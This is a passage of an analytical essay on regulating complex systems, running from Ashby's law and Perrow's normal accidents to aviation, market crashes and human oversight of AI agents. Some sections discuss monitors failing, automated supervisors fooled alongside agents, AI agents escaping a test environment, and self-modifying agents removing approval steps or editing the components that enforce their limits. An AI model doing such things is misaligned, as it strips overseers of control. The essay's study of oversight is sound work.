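The law doesn't measure how bad the outcomes are. An owner who cared about comfort would run the cooler at full power whenever the weather added 3 degrees or more, which would leave the room 1, 2 or 3 degrees too warm instead of always 3. The room would be more comfortable, even though this strategy has four possible outcomes instead of two.

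### Buffers and a bacterium

Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general form, with every variety measured as a logarithm:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

E stands for the essential variables, which the regulator has to keep within bounds. K is buffering, the variety that the system absorbs without the regulator responding. Suppose the room in the example has thick walls, so that 0 or 1 degree of heat leaves it unchanged, 2 or 3 degrees warm it by 1, and 4 or 5 warm it by 2. The walls merge six disturbances into three, which provides 1 bit of buffering. Three settings are now enough to keep the room on target.

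A popular version of the law leaves K out and holds that a regulator must have at least as much variety as whatever disturbs it. F. Heylighen and C. Joslyn's Principia Cybernetica Web page gives a counterexample, a bacterium looking for food and avoiding poisons. It has only two actions, raising or lowering the rate of its random movements. Yet it copes with an environment full of different dangers and opportunities, because blind movement is normally enough to bring it somewhere better.

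The bacterium does not break the law, because the table's assumption doesn't hold for it. The same response ("keep moving") leads from many different bad places to the same acceptable outcome. A regulator therefore needs a separate response only for each kind of disturbance that requires different treatment, and there may be few such kinds.

A company that can restore the previous version of a model is in a similar position. OpenAI removed the flattering version of GPT-4o by putting the old one back, and the same action would have removed almost any other fault in that update. OpenAI needed to notice that something was wrong, but not to know which change had caused it. Rollback cannot undo harm that has already happened.

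Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls Ashby's law "a limited tautology" and warns that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook good options. The bacterium example supports this warning. But a tautology can still be useful. Nobody needs an experiment to know that a clinic with ten beds cannot take eleven inpatients. Anyone who applies the law to a real regulator has to show that its assumption holds for that regulator, which people who quote the slogan rarely try to do.

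### Must a regulator contain a model?

Hayek complained that planners lacked knowledge, and a theorem by Conant and Ashby seems to make knowledge a strict requirement for regulation. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), they set out to show that anyone who wants to regulate a system has to model it. Their optimal regulator makes the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible. Entropy measures how scattered the outcomes are, and it is zero when the outcome is always the same.

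The proof is short. If an optimal regulator sometimes gave one response and sometimes another in the same state of the system, and the two led to different outcomes, it could reduce the scatter of outcomes by favouring the response that leads to the more common one. But an optimal regulator has no room for improvement, so all the responses it uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome. It can drop all but one of them without affecting the result. This leaves a list with one response for each state, which Conant and Ashby call a model.

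This is a weak sense of "model". The bold entries in the cooler table form such a list, and so does the rule "always do nothing" in a system where doing nothing works best, even though that rule contains no information about the system. Conant and Ashby also concede that some optimal regulators are not models even in this sense. They dismiss these as unnecessarily complex, so the theorem covers only the simplest optimal regulators.

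*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) says the original theorem's paper has perhaps "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". Wentworth then looks for conditions under which a regulator must build an internal model of the system. According to a 2023 repost's summary of the essay, his answer is an information bottleneck, where a regulator that can pass on only a limited amount of what it learns may need a model to do its job. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the original proof to systems where chance also affects the outcome.

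Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, repair the theorem differently. They call an agent a good regulator if the agent and its environment, started in the right states, stay within a chosen set of good states forever. They prove that an observer can interpret any such agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them from sensory input. The result needs few assumptions, but the agent's model of its environment is partly the observer's interpretation, and it may be trivial.

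None of this shows that a regulator of AI needs a detailed theory of how AI works. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that the original theorem depends on premises that are highly unlikely to hold in real settings. Good models do help regulators, because they allow better predictions.

### Being quick enough

Chin and colleagues point out that variety has a time dimension. A heating system powerful enough for any blizzard will still let the room freeze if its thermostat reads the temperature only once a year. They also distinguish what a system can do (its intrinsic variety) from what it will actually do in operation (its effective variety), and only effective variety counts towards control. For example, a public agency with the power to recall any product has high intrinsic variety, but it has little effective variety if it has no staff to investigate complaints.

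It also matters when a regulator learns of trouble. Conant and Ashby give the example of a cow. Ordinarily, nerves in its skin detect cold air, and its body reacts before its temperature falls. Its brain also makes the body generate heat when its blood cools, but this mechanism alone would always act late, because the blood has to cool first. An office that waits for complaints likewise responds only after something has gone wrong.

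### Ten people and 200 agents

Suppose 200 AI agents work around the clock for a company. Each takes 30 actions an hour that could matter to somebody, such as sending a payment or changing a customer's record. That makes 144,000 actions a day. Ten people review these actions for six hours a day each. At three minutes per action, they can check 1,200 a day, fewer than one in a hundred. Checking every action at that pace would take 1,200 reviewers.

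Under Ashby's inequality, the office can close such a gap by reducing the agents' variety, expanding its own range of responses, or adding buffers. Minutes of review are a cruder measure than variety, but they limit the variety of the office's responses because nobody can respond to a case they never see.

Restricting the agents is usually the cheapest step. The company could narrow their permissions so that they work on copies of records instead of the originals. If nine actions in ten could then do no lasting harm, 14,400 actions a day would still need checking. The restrictions would also make the agents less useful.

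Next, the office can help its reviewers work faster. Software that shows what an agent intends, what it is about to change and how this differs from its usual behaviour might cut a review from three minutes to one. The ten reviewers could then handle 3,600 cases a day. This is a quarter of the cases that need review, so the company adds an automatic filter that approves three in four actions and sends the rest to a person.

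The office can now keep up, but it has no spare capacity. With shifts spread evenly over the day, reviewers can handle 150 cases an hour, and 150 arrive. When an incident doubles the arrivals for two hours, 300 extra cases pile up and the office never clears them. One more reviewer would clear the pile in about 20 hours. Holding risky actions until someone has approved them also stops a backlog from causing harm, though the agents then work no faster than the people. Automatic circuit breakers can serve the same purpose.

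*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) proposes a rule of this kind for companies that use AI agents. Under this rule, the variety of the human overseers, multiplied by the gain from tools such as automatic triage and summaries, must be at least as great as the variety of the agents, even at the busiest moment. A company that finds a gap should not deploy the agents. The agents handle routine cases, an AI system investigates unusual ones, and people decide the most serious.

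They also argue that the easier a company makes it to launch new agents, the faster it loses the ability to oversee them. Agents affect one another, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, while 200 form 19,900.

The practical advice is sound, but the mathematics is weaker than it looks. Telukunta and colleagues state the law in terms of information as H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A | O), where H(O) is the variety of the oversight system and H(A) is the variety of the agents' behaviour. The right-hand side is the information the two share, which can never exceed H(O), so every oversight system meets this condition, even one that does nothing. Their rule about human variety and gain is a real test, but only for a company that can measure both sides.

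They also claim that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically", because the behaviour of agents multiplies while human capacity stays fixed. The bacterium is a counterexample to this slogan. One person with a switch can stop 200 agents whatever they are doing, if stopping is safe and the person knows when to do it. Knowing when to stop them is harder, and limited review time does put an unaided person at a disadvantage there.

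Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to understand them, intervene and override them. Telukunta and colleagues are right that without enough capacity, these people provide only nominal oversight. A reviewer who must review 1,000 actions an hour can legally refuse any of them, but has only 3.6 seconds to decide on each.

### Machines as deputies

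The filter in the example decides 10,800 cases a day on its own, three times as many as the people do, so it is in effect a deputy. Large organisations have long kept deputies in check by limiting their authority in writing, making spot checks, letting people complain to the deputy's superior, and keeping the power to dismiss. Telukunta and colleagues recommend similar measures for AI oversight, such as override rights attached to named roles, quarterly drills in using them, and severe alerts that go straight to an accountable executive.

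Spot checks work less well here than they do on human deputies. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the 14,400 risky actions is harmful and that the filter sends 95% of the harmful ones to a reviewer. About five a week still get through, or one in every 15,000 actions the filter approves. Reviewers who sampled those approvals at random would need, on average, more than four days of doing nothing else to find one. The office could plant harmful actions to see whether the filter catches them, but this tests only for kinds of harm that somebody has already thought of.

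An automated supervisor may also share the weaknesses of the agents it watches. If both run on the same underlying model, a forged invoice that fools one may well fool the other. Telukunta and colleagues therefore want the supervisor and the agents to run on different models wherever a failure would be serious. This lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, and the supervisor still needs supervision.

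Chin and colleagues describe a trade-off between variety, the range of responses a subordinate can make, and alignment, the agreement between the subordinate's goals and those of the whole. A delivery company that lets drivers choose their own routes copes better with a closed road, but it also gives them more chances to pursue their own aims. Tighter rules reverse both effects. A filter that only compares payments with a fixed limit is predictable but easy to get around. Giving it more ways to assess a payment helps it catch more but makes it harder to check.

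AI companies face the same choice in their laboratories. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic intend AI to do most of the work of developing better AI, with people eventually reading the results of experiments and reviewing reports written by AI systems. Ashby, in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (reprinted 1991), related his law to a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, which limits how much error a correction channel can remove. In the companies' plan, the reports are the correction channel, so people can correct only what the reports let them see.

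### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public over how much decision-making people should hand to AI. Dean Ball, who compared neural networks to markets and is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, had helped prompt the argument with a lecture at Harvard in October. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus”* (2026), he described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will take over running companies and governments, and said people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. OpenAI published a version of the lecture on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own. A week earlier, *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) had reported that many people in San Francisco regarded rule by a benevolent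 AI as one of the better outcomes.

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 25 November, cited unnamed people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic. They said that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once it is safe. The article also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decided worse.

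Rivals had already objected to the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

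Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (quoted in Castro (2026), *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposed handing government to AI but thought that letting it do particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, was clearly desirable in many cases. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills (2026), *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him (Constantin (2026), *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did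 not address his earlier remarks.

In their statements, Wang and Altman don't say which decisions a person must keep or how that person could keep up with the machines. Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is clearer, but many delegated tasks together can amount to governing. In the office with 200 agents, people still write the rules but personally decide only 3,600 of 144,000 actions a day. Whether they still govern depends on whether they can see what the agents and the filter are doing, change the rules and withdraw the delegation in time. In a 2024 essay, Amodei also described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, which looks more like governing than like driving a car.

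Supporters of delegation often cite self-driving cars, arguing that people should let the cars drive once statistics show they are safer than human drivers. This is a good argument for cars because they make millions of similar trips, and a crash adds to the statistics without stopping the other cars. It is much weaker for a decision that people face once, such as whether to let an AI system build its successor without supervision, because no such statistics exist. Amodei seems to recognise the difference, since he wrote in the same post that it may make sense to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems on its own.

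## Are accidents in complex systems unavoidable?

A regulator with enough responses and enough time to use them can still fail when small faults combine in a way nobody expected. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will produce such combinations sooner or later, however hard people try to prevent them. If he was right, good governance can delay disasters in these technologies but not rule them out, and society should redesign the most dangerous ones or give them up.

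*Normal Accidents* opens with somebody missing an interview because several things go wrong in one morning. The coffee pot cracks, the keys are inside the locked house, the neighbour's car has a dead generator and the buses are on strike. Each problem is trivial on its own. Perrow attributes the missed interview to the way they combined rather than to any one of them.

### Complexity and coupling

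Perrow sorts systems by two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in unplanned and hard-to-see ways. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another has this property, because a fault in one process can show up in the other. Perrow calls systems without it, such as assembly lines, linear. A system is tightly coupled if it has no slack, so that a failure in one part spreads before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can replace an absent teacher and delay or reverse a bad decision.

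| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing | Universities, research firms |

Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are prone to what Perrow calls system accidents, in which several failures interact in a way that designers, procedures and training did not anticipate. Far more often, a single component breaks, with familiar consequences. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry from about 2001, Perrow calls system accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even though they may be very rare.

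Engineers usually respond to a risk by adding a backup or an alarm, but each addition is one more part that can interact with the rest. The Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan suffered a partial meltdown in 1966 when a piece of zirconium broke off and blocked the flow of coolant. The builders had installed it as an extra safety feature, according to *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011). Backups can also encourage people to take risks. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 partly because it trusted a second rubber seal to hold if the first failed. The first seal's failure caused the second to fail, and seven astronauts died.

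Perrow also argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled need conflicting kinds of control. Tight coupling requires central command, because events move fast and only people at the top of the organisation see the whole system. But operators on the spot also need discretion, because only they can make sense of the strange combinations of small faults that arise in complex systems. He knew no way to have both without a massive and inefficient redesign.

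### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed his theory from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. In a reactor of this type, one loop of water carries heat from the core to a second loop, whose water turns to steam and drives a turbine. At about 4 a.m. the pumps in the second loop stopped, probably because water had leaked into the air lines that controlled some valves. The same leak had occurred at least twice before.

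| Time after the pumps stopped | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | The turbine shuts down automatically. |
| 8 seconds | Pressure has risen in the first loop and a relief valve has opened. The reactor stops its chain reaction, but radioactive decay still heats the core. |
| 13 seconds | The relief valve should close but sticks open. |
| 14 seconds | An operator sees that the emergency pumps for the second loop are running. He misses two lights showing that closed valves block their water. |
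| 2 minutes | Other emergency pumps start to pour about 1,000 gallons a minute into the first loop. |
| 4½ minutes | Operators switch one of these pumps off and cut the other to under 100 gallons a minute. |
| 5½ minutes | Water around the core begins to boil. |
| 8 minutes | An operator finds the closed valves and opens them. |
| 1¼ to 1¾ hours | The pumps that circulate water through the core shake violently, and operators turn them off. |
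| 2 hours 22 minutes | Someone closes a backup valve, which stops the leak. |

The operators' decision to cut the emergency water made sense given what they could see. A light on the control panel went out when the power holding the relief valve open went off, so they assumed the valve had closed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that no instrument showed the water level in the reactor vessel. Staff relied instead on the level in a connected tank, the pressurizer. Steam forming around the core pushed water into that tank, so the gauge rose as the core lost water. The operators had been trained never to let the tank fill completely. About 100 alarms went off within minutes, and one operator later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

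More than half the core melted. The containment building held, and the 2 million people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

Perrow counts four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island put more weight on people and institutions, and found that deficient training had left the operators unprepared. According to AIP's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*, the Commission's main conclusion was that the problem lay more with people than with equipment.

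An earlier incident complicates Perrow's claim that the designers had not conceived of steam misleading the operators in this way. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The pressurizer level rose there too, and the operators cut the emergency water, but the reactor was at low power and they closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox then urged the company to warn other plants, but no warning reached Three Mile Island. The accident on which Perrow built his theory was therefore partly a failure to pass on a known danger.

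Perrow did not count Challenger, the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, the Chernobyl explosion or the Exxon Valdez oil spill as system accidents because, in his view, people made large and avoidable mistakes. This leaves rather few catastrophes that nobody could have prevented. He also thought luck kept the number of catastrophes down. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in the United States in 20 years that could have been as deadly, but other necessary conditions, such as the wrong wind and a crowd nearby, were missing.

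### Aircraft carriers and air traffic control

An aircraft carrier's flight deck seems to combine complexity with tight coupling, yet its crew launches and lands jets every few minutes. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) asked how crews manage this. No one on or off the ship can know every task needed to fly the aircraft safely, so many small groups share the work. The researchers found flexible authority beneath the formal hierarchy, though they had expected a military organisation run strictly by its rules. Even the lowest-ranking sailor may stop a landing, and at least three people check the setting of the gear that catches the aircraft.

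This became the model of a high-reliability organisation, which handles great hazards with few accidents because its members look for trouble, report it and defer to whoever knows most. It suggests an answer to Perrow's dilemma, since a crew can have central command in ordinary times and local discretion in a crisis. The US Navy's annual aircraft losses fell from 776 in 1954 to seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. But these are totals, not rates per flight, and the aircraft and ships changed greatly over those six decades.

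Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, doubts that the carriers are evidence against Perrow's theory. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), which she wrote with Dulac and other colleagues, argues that the systems in these studies were loosely coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. A sailor may stop a landing without knowing the whole situation because stopping it is nearly always safe. At a busy airport, by contrast, a pilot who breaks off a landing may come close to another aircraft taking off from a crossing runway.

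The researchers also picked organisations with good records and then described their habits, which doesn't show that the habits produced the records. They wrote that the crews had "nearly full knowledge" of the technology and "relatively stable technical processes", and few companies that build something new have either.

### Safety as a control problem

Leveson and colleagues accept much of what Perrow wrote about complexity and coupling. They reject his conclusion because he treats redundancy as the main way to improve safety, and engineers have better methods. They can replace a dangerous material, separate parts that don't need to touch, or make a mistake impossible. If two hoses must never be joined, giving them incompatible connectors works better than a checklist. Engineers can also prepare for accidents without foreseeing every cause, as they do when they equip a ship with lifeboats.

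Leveson argues that both Perrow and the high-reliability researchers confuse safety with reliability. More reliable parts would not have saved the Mars Polar Lander, for example, which was lost in 1999 although all its parts worked as specified. Unfolding the landing legs produced a brief signal, as engineers expected. The software mistook the signal for a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still descending.

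Leveson therefore treats safety as a control problem. Designers identify the losses they want to prevent and the limits on the system's behaviour that would prevent them. They then assign a person or device to enforce each limit, with feedback on whether it holds. That person or device relies on a model of the system's state, and many accidents begin when the model is wrong. At Three Mile Island, the light showed the electrical command to the valve instead of the valve's position, so the feedback was faulty before anyone made a decision.

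In *Safety-III*, a later paper mainly about hospitals, Leveson applies the idea to a real case. A nurse did not give a patient a medicine before an operation, and the patient was harmed. The operation was of a new type, similar operations had not required the medicine, and nobody had told the nurse about the change. The doctor was confused too, and the electronic record was never meant to show who was responsible. A conventional inquiry would call the nurse's omission the root cause, but retraining her would fix none of these other problems.

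### What could refute these theories?

Perrow's theory predicts that complex, tightly coupled systems will keep having system accidents. It gives no rate, so a decade without such an accident is not evidence against it. The theory may also be circular, because Perrow admitted in a footnote, which Leveson and colleagues quote, that he might have inferred some systems' places on the grid from how often they had accidents.

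Leveson and colleagues add that the grid predicts accidents poorly, since nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon by accident. They also cite dangerous refineries and chemical plants as evidence that "manufacturing" is in the wrong cell, which is less fair because Perrow put chemical plants among the complex and tightly coupled systems. A better test would measure complexity and coupling first and count accidents afterwards. Perrow cites a 1999 study by Wolf and Berniker that did this for petroleum and chemical plants and supported him. Such results show that complexity and coupling raise the risk of accidents, which is a weaker claim than saying accidents are inevitable.

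According to high-reliability theory, organisations with the right habits will have fewer accidents, so a fair test would choose organisations by their habits and then track their accidents. Leveson says that some organisations that followed the principles "religiously" had terrible accidents, and cites the Texas City refinery explosion and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. But picking disasters and looking back has the same flaw as picking successes, because both methods choose organisations by their outcomes.

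Leveson's own claim, that accidents come from inadequate control, can hardly be disproved, because after any accident an investigator can point to a limit that nobody enforced. Like Ashby's law, it is most useful for organising a search. But there would be good evidence against her method if teams using it found no more hazards than other teams, or if their systems had just as many accidents.

### Commercial aviation

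Perrow put aircraft among the complex and tightly coupled systems. In his encyclopedia entry he predicted that the growth of air travel would bring catastrophic accidents "on a monthly basis", although he also noted that the accident rate had fallen. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety*, calculated passengers' risk of death worldwide:

| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
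|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk of flying fell by a factor of almost 40 while the number of flights grew greatly. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted one fatal accident in 37 million flights in 2023 and seven in 40.6 million in 2024, or about 0.03 and 0.17 per million flights. In 2025 a collision over Washington killed 67 people and an Air India crash killed 260, so the decline has not been smooth. Still, Perrow's forecast of monthly catastrophes was wrong.

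He could reply that aviation has become less complex and less tightly coupled. He himself noted that a jet engine is simpler than a piston engine, and that separation rules loosened the coupling in air traffic control. But if engineers can make a system safer in these ways, its accidents were avoidable.

The industry also learned to pass on warnings, which Babcock & Wilcox had failed to do. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance, and 92 people died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake, but United had warned only its own pilots. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which waives penalties for most unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. The National Transportation Safety Board, which neither regulates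 nor promotes airlines, investigates serious accidents and publishes its findings.

Safety equipment has had mixed effects. Devices that warn pilots of approaching ground have prevented many crashes. Collision warnings have prevented others, but they contributed to one over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002. The device in one aircraft instructed the crew to climb while the controller told them to descend. They followed the controller, the other crew followed its own device's instruction to descend, and 71 people died in the collision. Perrow had warned about this kind of accident, in which a safety device creates a new way to fail. Aviation authorities later clarified that pilots must follow the device, so installing the devices was not a mistake despite the new danger.

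Reports do little good if nobody acts on them. After the 2025 Washington collision, investigators found that the FAA already had data showing 15,214 occasions in just over three years when an airliner and a helicopter had come close to each other near the airport. On 85 of them, the two were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

Better engines, simulators and navigation also helped make flying safer, so we cannot tell from the figures how much of the improvement came from reporting and investigation. Still, the figures show that people can make a complex and hazardous system far safer over several decades, as long as they keep fixing the problems they find.

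### The Flash Crash and Knight Capital

Automated share trading leaves people much less time to intervene than a reactor or an airliner does. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 5% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. The two US market regulators reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

At 2:32 p.m., when investors were already nervous, a fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It had set its program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them, largely to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period after 2:45, the high-frequency traders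 traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard on the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise. By then the disruption had spread to individual shares. Many firms' systems had paused trading because the prices looked wrong, which left so few buyers and sellers that some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

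In *The Flash Crash*, Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle and colleagues (2017) examined the futures market's audit records and concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. These traders did not change their usual behaviour as prices fell. The official account was also incomplete. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016. The charges came five years after the crash, even though investigators had complete electronic records.

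The crash fits Leveson's account better than Perrow's, because Perrow's system accidents begin with failures, but the selling program ran as its owner had instructed.

The failure of Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, was more ordinary. On 1 August 2012 the firm began using new trading software, which a technician had failed to copy to one of its eight servers. A signal meant for the new software activated an old function on that server, which kept sending orders after customers' requests had been filled. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and that Knight lost more than $460 million. Staff had received 97 automatic emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts. Engineers trying to fix the fault removed the new software from the seven servers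 where it worked, which made the problem worse. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, they acted sensibly given what they mistakenly believed about the system. However, a second person checking the installation could have prevented the loss.

### Pauses and price bands

After the Flash Crash, US regulators built more slack into the market, a form of the buffering in Ashby's law. Since 2013, price bands have blocked trades at prices too far from a share's average over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the limit is 5% in either direction. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Separate circuit breakers stop the whole stock market for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% in a day, and close it for the day at 20%.

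The market-wide circuit breakers tripped on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that they had worked as intended, and found little evidence that traders rushed to sell as the threshold approached. But in China, new breakers closed the market on two of the first four trading days of 2016, and regulators suspended them.

Pausing trading in one asset can also disrupt trading in others. On 24 August 2015, US price bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many of the funds held baskets of shares, and traders could not work out what a fund was worth while shares in its basket were not trading, so some funds fell much further than the shares they held. When the pound plunged in October 2016, a pause in the futures market removed a price that other traders relied on, and some withdrew from the currency market.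 Regulators have since improved the way US shares reopen after a pause.

These pauses have prevented some disorderly trading, though nobody knows exactly how much. They are a mild version of the remedy Perrow recommended, since they loosen the coupling without abolishing the market. They work because halting a market briefly does little harm, whereas a power grid or an aircraft in flight cannot be paused.

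### AI on Perrow's grid

Early in 2023, in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy placed AI on the complex side of the grid but did not yet consider it tightly coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another. That changed quickly, and companies now run teams of AI agents that call other models and use software tools, often with no person in between. Bianchi and colleagues suggested loosening the coupling by asking the user to confirm each important action. The office with 200 agents shows how much human time this would take.

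They also proposed two additions to the grid: AI is available to almost anyone, unlike a reactor, and it is incomplete, because it works only some of the time and can fail in unfamiliar conditions. Both seem right. Their claim that Chernobyl unfolded much as Perrow had outlined is weaker, since Perrow said it was not a system accident.

Newer research focuses on companies more than machines. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) takes its central idea from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster. Engineers had seen damage to the shuttle's seals on earlier flights. Without anyone needing to break a rule or intend harm, each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, until the people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that launching was unsafe.

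Barkett and colleagues see the same conditions at the leading AI companies, which compete hard, treat earlier releases without disaster as evidence of safety, and separate safety researchers from the people who decide on releases. The companies also write and run most of their own safety tests. The paper cites the AI agents that escaped an OpenAI test environment in July 2026. Its proposed remedies include independent investigators and confidential incident reports, modeled on aviation, and a rule requiring new evidence of safety for each wider release.

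The paper concedes that the same facts would fit companies that are learning from experience. It proposes distinguishing learning from drift by checking whether companies revise their safety policies after new safety findings or after moves by competitors. Until someone does this across many revisions, drift in AI companies remains only a plausible hypothesis. OpenAI's release of GPT-4o despite some testers' unease does not show normalisation, which requires a series of bad decisions rather than one.

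Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, disagree more directly with Perrow's pessimism. They argue that before most disasters, people knew about the hazards but did not act, because of money, haste or a culture that discouraged bad news. For AI, they want critics to have real influence over decisions. They also warn that a model with good test scores can still be part of a dangerous system. In their example, an algorithm used past spending to judge how much care patients needed. It underestimated the needs of Black patients because less had been spent on them for equivalent conditions. The developers had worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure introduced it.

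The Davis-Besse case supports Kroll and colleagues, but their method and Barkett's share a weakness that Perrow pointed out. After an accident, investigators blame whatever conditions they find, and nobody investigates the plants that had the same conditions and no accident. Rushed projects and ignored warnings, for example, are also common in companies that never have a disaster.

### Systems that redesign themselves

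Much of what made reactors and aircraft safer depends on the fact that they do not redesign themselves. When investigators find a fault in an airliner, the finding applies to hundreds of others of the same type. An agent that rewrites its scaffold may no longer contain the code that failed, and other copies of it may have changed in different ways. Its safety record is also less useful than an aircraft's, because a thousand safe tasks are weaker evidence about the next one if the agent has since given itself new tools.

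Self-modification can also move a system on Perrow's grid. An agent that connects itself to a payment service, or removes a slow approval step to save time, tightens its own coupling without any engineer deciding to do so. Leveson's method has a similar difficulty. Designers who use it must know which component enforces each limit, and an agent with access to its own code might change that component. The limits and the records of the agent's actions therefore have to stay where the agent cannot edit them.

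AI is easier to study than a reactor in one respect. If the company keeps an exact copy of every version, engineers can rerun any of them under the same conditions, whereas nobody could repeat the night at Three Mile Island with the relief valve closed.

Aviation's worst recent failure involved a design that changed after approval. As Barkett and colleagues recount, Boeing fitted larger engines to the 737 and added software to correct their effect on handling. The software was meant to act only in rare conditions, but during development Boeing gave it more authority and let it rely on a single sensor. Each change was assessed and found acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the regulator, and the company presented the aircraft as a variant of an existing model instead of a new one. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing made those changes over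 several years, with engineers reviewing each one. A self-modifying AI agent may make as many in an afternoon, so anyone who approves it has to decide in advance how much it may change before the approval lapses.

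## When in a technology's life can it be regulated?

The Collingridge dilemma suggests that there may be no good time to step in and regulate a changing technology, because those who oversee it must choose between acting in ignorance and acting too late. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out the dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Once the harms are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

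*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) describes Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Today these effects are easy to see but hard to change.

### What makes a technology hard to change

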